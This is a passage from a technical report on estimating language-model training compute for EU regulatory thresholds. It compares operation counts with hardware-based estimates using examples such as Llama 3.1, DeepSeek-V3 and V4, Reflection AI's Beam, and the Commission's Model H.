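6ND also leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without it and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with it, a difference of about 7%. About 95% of the training used sequences of around 8,000 tokens, and the rest used sequences of about 131,000.

The ratio L/(12w) from the first section, where L is the text's length and w the model's width, gives nearly the same result. Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4% on the short texts and 67% on the long ones. The long texts account for almost half of what attention adds, though they make up only a twentieth of the training. An omission of 7% exceeds the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows, but the Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%.

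In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for its formula, Kaplan and colleagues compare a twelfth of the context length with the model's width, and not with the number of parameters as the Commission does. The difference is large for a model with one billion parameters and a width of 2,048 that trains on texts of 131,072 tokens. A twelfth of the length is about 10,900:

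- By the Commission's test, one billion is far more than 10,900, so 6PD is accurate enough.
- By Kaplan and colleagues' test, 2,048 is much less than 10,900, so it is not.

Attention adds 5.3 times as many FLOP as the 6ND formula counts. With 3 trillion tokens at this length, 6ND gives 1.8 × 10²² FLOP and the full count is about 1.1 × 10²³, which is above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Epoch AI's formula for attention layers would double the attention FLOP, because it counts each token as attending to the whole text and not only to earlier tokens.

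Sparse attention makes the addition much smaller. In the version that DeepSeek introduced in 2025, a small indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the model attends only to a fixed number of tokens with the highest scores. Once a text is longer than that number, the attention FLOP per token stops growing, but the indexer's FLOP per token keeps growing. L/(12w) no longer applies, so the provider has to count attention and the indexer separately. It also has to count each stage of training separately, because *DeepSeek-V4* describes a first stage with dense attention.

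The indexer can perform more operations than the attention that follows it. In about half of its layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses every four tokens into one entry and selects 1,024 of these entries. The published settings imply that, on a text of a million tokens, the indexer in such a layer performs about seven times as many operations as the attention. These operations are in FP4, but the equal-counting rule counts them in full.

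DeepSeek's efficiency figures do not follow that rule. It reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 at a million tokens, but it measures them in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". A chart in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses a bit-weighted count with BF16 as the reference. A provider would have to convert such figures back before using them in an EU estimate.

Counting attention probably puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the EU threshold, even though the model uses compressed attention. Its 6ND count is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Attention adds roughly 6% on full texts of 4,096 tokens, the length at which training started, bringing the total to about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Longer texts and later training stages such as reinforcement learning add more. The Commission's 30% margin would seem to let a provider report the lower figure anyway, but that is hard to justify when all these omissions make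 the count too low.

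## Estimating from hardware: peak speed and utilisation

Two of the four numbers in the hardware formula, the number of chips and the running time, come from logs or technical reports and are usually reliable. Most errors come from the peak speed, which differs between numeric formats, and from utilisation, a term engineers use for several different percentages.

### What "utilisation" can mean

- Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations the model needs per second, divided by the chips' peak performance.
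- Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the same ratio with repeated calculations included in the numerator.
- Busy time is the percentage of time in which a chip was running any program at all. Monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi display this figure.

The terms MFU and HFU both come from a 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. The two values are often close. NVIDIA's *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reported an MFU of 51.4% and an HFU of 52.8% for a 175-billion-parameter model.

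The percentage of time a chip is busy does not show how many operations it performs. A chip waiting for data from memory still counts as busy, so the figure can be close to 100% while the chip performs only a fifth of the operations it could. In that case, a provider that used this figure as the utilisation in the formula would overstate its training compute about fivefold.

The European Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it. MFU is the only one of the three measures that fits the Commission's other rules, because it excludes repeated calculations. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the share of peak performance achieved, but they also use "GPU utilisation" for the monitoring figure when discussing chips that run several programs at once.

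Developers calculate MFU by measuring how many tokens the chips process per second, multiplying by the FLOP per token (6N plus a term for attention) and dividing by the chips' peak speed, as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) explains. A provider that puts its own MFU into the hardware formula therefore mostly reproduces the operation count used to calculate that MFU. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source.

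The Frontier Model Forum avoids the problem by assuming 100% utilisation. It multiplies chip-days by peak speed, which gives an upper bound. This works well for screening, because a model whose upper bound is below a threshold needs no further calculation. As an estimate, it is typically too high by a factor of two or more.

### Activation recomputation

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Developers can save memory by discarding the activations and calculating them a second time. Full recomputation repeats the whole forward pass, as *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes, so the count rises by a third:

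2ND (forward) + 2ND (forward again) + 4ND (backward) = 8ND

Selective recomputation adds much less computation because it repeats only the parts of attention that take a lot of memory but little arithmetic. In the NVIDIA study, it added 2.7% to the FLOP for a model the size of GPT-3.

The same study shows how much MFU and HFU can differ. A training step for the 175-billion-parameter model took 18.1 seconds with full recomputation, and 13.8 seconds with selective recomputation and a better way of dividing the work between chips. The slower version's MFU is about 39%, but its HFU is still about 52%, because its chips were as active as the faster version's. An analyst who used the HFU would overstate the training compute by a third.

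The Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation. Counting it would raise a model's total from 6ND to 8ND, which would take a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.07 × 10²⁵, above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The Forum argues that recomputation only replaces information the chips could have stored and does not make the model more capable.

Casper and colleagues would count recomputation, multiplications by zero, and the compute spent on discarded versions of a model. Their case is stronger for discarded versions, because the developer can learn from them, than for recomputation, which only reproduces numbers the chips have already calculated. Counting recomputation would also give the same model a higher total on chips with less memory. But an auditor who measures a chip's activity directly would see all the operations, and would have to trust the developer about how many were repeats.

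### Choosing the peak speed

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the peak speed matters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, but it has the same peak speeds in the formats that matter here. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation could arrive at three different totals:

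| Peak speed used | FLOP/s per chip | Total at 40% | Upper bound at 100% | Utilisation implied by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| FP8 | 1,979 trillion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| FP8 with 2:4 sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9% |

The last column compares the 6ND count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the upper bound. At 40% utilisation, only the BF16 peak gives a total close to that count, and the sparse peak gives one above the EU threshold.

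Using the sparse peak is a mistake, but an easy one to make because NVIDIA lists the H100's speeds with sparsity in its data sheet and notes this in a footnote. The sparse figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so a model without 2:4 sparsity can reach at most half of it. Erben and colleagues appear to recommend the sparse peak for models trained with 2:4 sparsity, which contradicts their own rule of counting only operations on non-zero weights.

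Combining the FP8 peak with the assumed 40% utilisation gives an estimate about twice too high, because 40% is typical of utilisation measured against a 16-bit peak. The FP8 peak seems to fit the advice of Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI, who both tell analysts to use the peak for the training format, since DeepSeek performed most of its matrix multiplications in FP8. But FP8 doubles the theoretical speed of the matrix multiplications, not of everything else. DeepSeek kept attention in higher precision, and its chips also had to exchange large amounts of data between experts.

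DeepSeek later reported its actual MFU in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) as 38.9%, measured against the BF16 peak even though the training was mostly in FP8. Against the FP8 peak, it would be 19.5%. These figures are slightly higher than those in the table because DeepSeek counts about 250 billion FLOP per token, including attention, while 6N gives 222 billion. DeepSeek also gives an MFU of 43.7%, which counts each token as attending to the whole text and not only to earlier tokens.

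*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, also calculates utilisation by dividing by the BF16 peak. An outsider who assumes a typical utilisation should therefore multiply it by the BF16 peak, even for an FP8 run. If the number of active parameters is missing, the benchmark's software uses total parameters, which for DeepSeek-V3 would give an impossible utilisation of more than 600%.

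Peak speed multiplied by utilisation gives the speed the chips actually achieved, so a developer can use any peak as long as the utilisation is calculated relative to the same peak.

This also applies to Erben and colleagues' advice on chips that run several formats at once, for example training in FP16 alongside inference in FP8. They recommend the peak of the shortest format as a cautious choice, and accept that it may overstate the total. The overstatement can be large if utilisation is assumed, but the choice of peak makes no difference if utilisation is measured.

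For a single run in mixed formats, an analyst can calculate a combined peak instead. Suppose a GB300, which is six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, performs 84% of its operations in FP4 and 16% in BF16. At full speed, 100 of these operations take as long as 84/6 + 16 = 30 BF16 operations. The combined peak is therefore 3.3 times the BF16 peak, and using the FP4 peak would overstate the total by a factor of 1.8.

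### Lower utilisation and lost time

Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Some recent runs are well below both ranges. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an MoE model with 23.4 billion active parameters that the company trained mostly in BF16. Pre-training used 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days. With the BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the formula gives:

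C ≈ 6,144 × (1.89 × 10⁶) × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just above the EU threshold. But Reflection AI trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third as much.

Beam's MFU was 21% when training ran smoothly and 18% on average. The average was lower because the job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and the chips typically needed another 34 minutes after a restart to reach 90% of their normal speed. Of the 21.9 days, 77% went into training steps that Reflection AI kept. The rest went into failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster.

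The Commission's formula needs the average utilisation over the whole period, which is about 18% × 77% ≈ 14%. With that figure, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the operation count. Erben and colleagues mention an estimate that chip failures during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%, so the losses vary a lot between runs.

DeepSeek's published hours may not include any lost time. The company says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the 2.664 million hours it reports. It may have calculated the total from the normal training speed instead of adding up the hours its chips were in use.

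Utilisation also changes during training. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection AI trained it on contexts of about 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at about 512,000 tokens. Some of this drop probably comes from how the company counts FLOP, because its MFU leaves out the part of attention that grows with context length.

Reinforcement learning compute is even harder to estimate from hardware. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks in this stage, which gives an upper bound of 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the BF16 peak. Beam's total, including pre-training, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP if the average utilisation was above about 12%. The company has not published its utilisation, which was probably low because most of the chips were generating text one token at a time, and chips doing this are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory.

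Counting operations narrows this down. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, excluding attention. The stage produced a little over 100 million attempts at tasks, so they would have to average roughly 360,000 tokens each for the model to reach the threshold. That seems unlikely, although Beam can handle texts of a million tokens.

### The Commission's Model H

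The Commission's FLOP estimate for one of its examples, Model H, appears to be about ten times too high. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips to train. The Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, which gave 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission does not name the model, but the details match Llama 3.2 1B. Meta reports 370,000 chip-hours for training it. Meta used 80GB H100s, the same chip as in the Commission's example, and Meta gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. The operation count is then:

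C ≈ 6 × (1.23 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

The two methods would agree only if utilisation were about 5%, not 50%. Attention cannot explain this tenfold gap. It adds about a fifth to the 6ND count on texts of 8,192 tokens, and even if Meta had used only texts of 131,072 tokens, the total would be about four and a half times the 6ND count.

The way Meta made the model may explain more. Meta removed parameters from a larger model and trained the smaller one to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, which describes a sister model. The 370,000 hours may include work on the larger model before Meta reduced it, but probably not generating the Llama 3.1 outputs, because Meta lists 86,000 hours for that separately. Or the chips may really have run at very low utilisation, which can happen when a developer spreads a small model over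 many chips.

The correction would move Model H from the highest count among the Commission's eight examples to the lowest, and below the 10²³ threshold that the examples are meant to support. The other examples would still support the threshold, since six of the seven are at or above it. Model H might still count as general-purpose, because the Commission's rule on reusing existing weights would add the compute that went into the larger model.

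### Error margins and combined estimates

Epoch AI labels its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. It normally labels an estimate "confident" if utilisation is the only guess. That label would have been slightly too optimistic for Beam with a guess of 40%, and much too optimistic for Model H with a guess of 50%. In both cases, though, the developer published enough for Epoch AI to use an operation count, which it prefers.

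In their main text, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not require developers to reveal a model's design. A regulator could also check chip-hours with a cloud provider. But in their annex, they recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates a and b, 2ab/(a + b), which is always closer to the lower one.

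For Beam, the harmonic mean of the operation count and the 40% estimate is 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still about 50% too high. For Model H, it is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the operation count. Averaging gives a guess about utilisation the same weight as published parameters and tokens. It would be better to treat a large gap between the two estimates as a sign that something is wrong and look for the cause. Elsewhere in their study, Erben and colleagues similarly suggest a more detailed calculation if the two methods differ significantly.

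They also compare the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68), with an R² of 0.897. The high R² means that the methods rank models similarly, but it is little help in judging a model close to a threshold. When a sample ranges from small models to very large ones, R² can be high even if individual estimates are off by a factor of two. The sample is also limited to models whose developers published enough information to apply both methods.

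An assumed utilisation of 40% stays within the Commission's 30% margin only if the true utilisation is between 28% and 52% of the same peak. The assumption would be within the margin for DeepSeek-V3 with the BF16 peak, but not with the FP8 peak, and it would be outside the margin for Beam. Providers have little reason to assume a figure, because they know how many tokens their chips process per second and how many operations each token takes.
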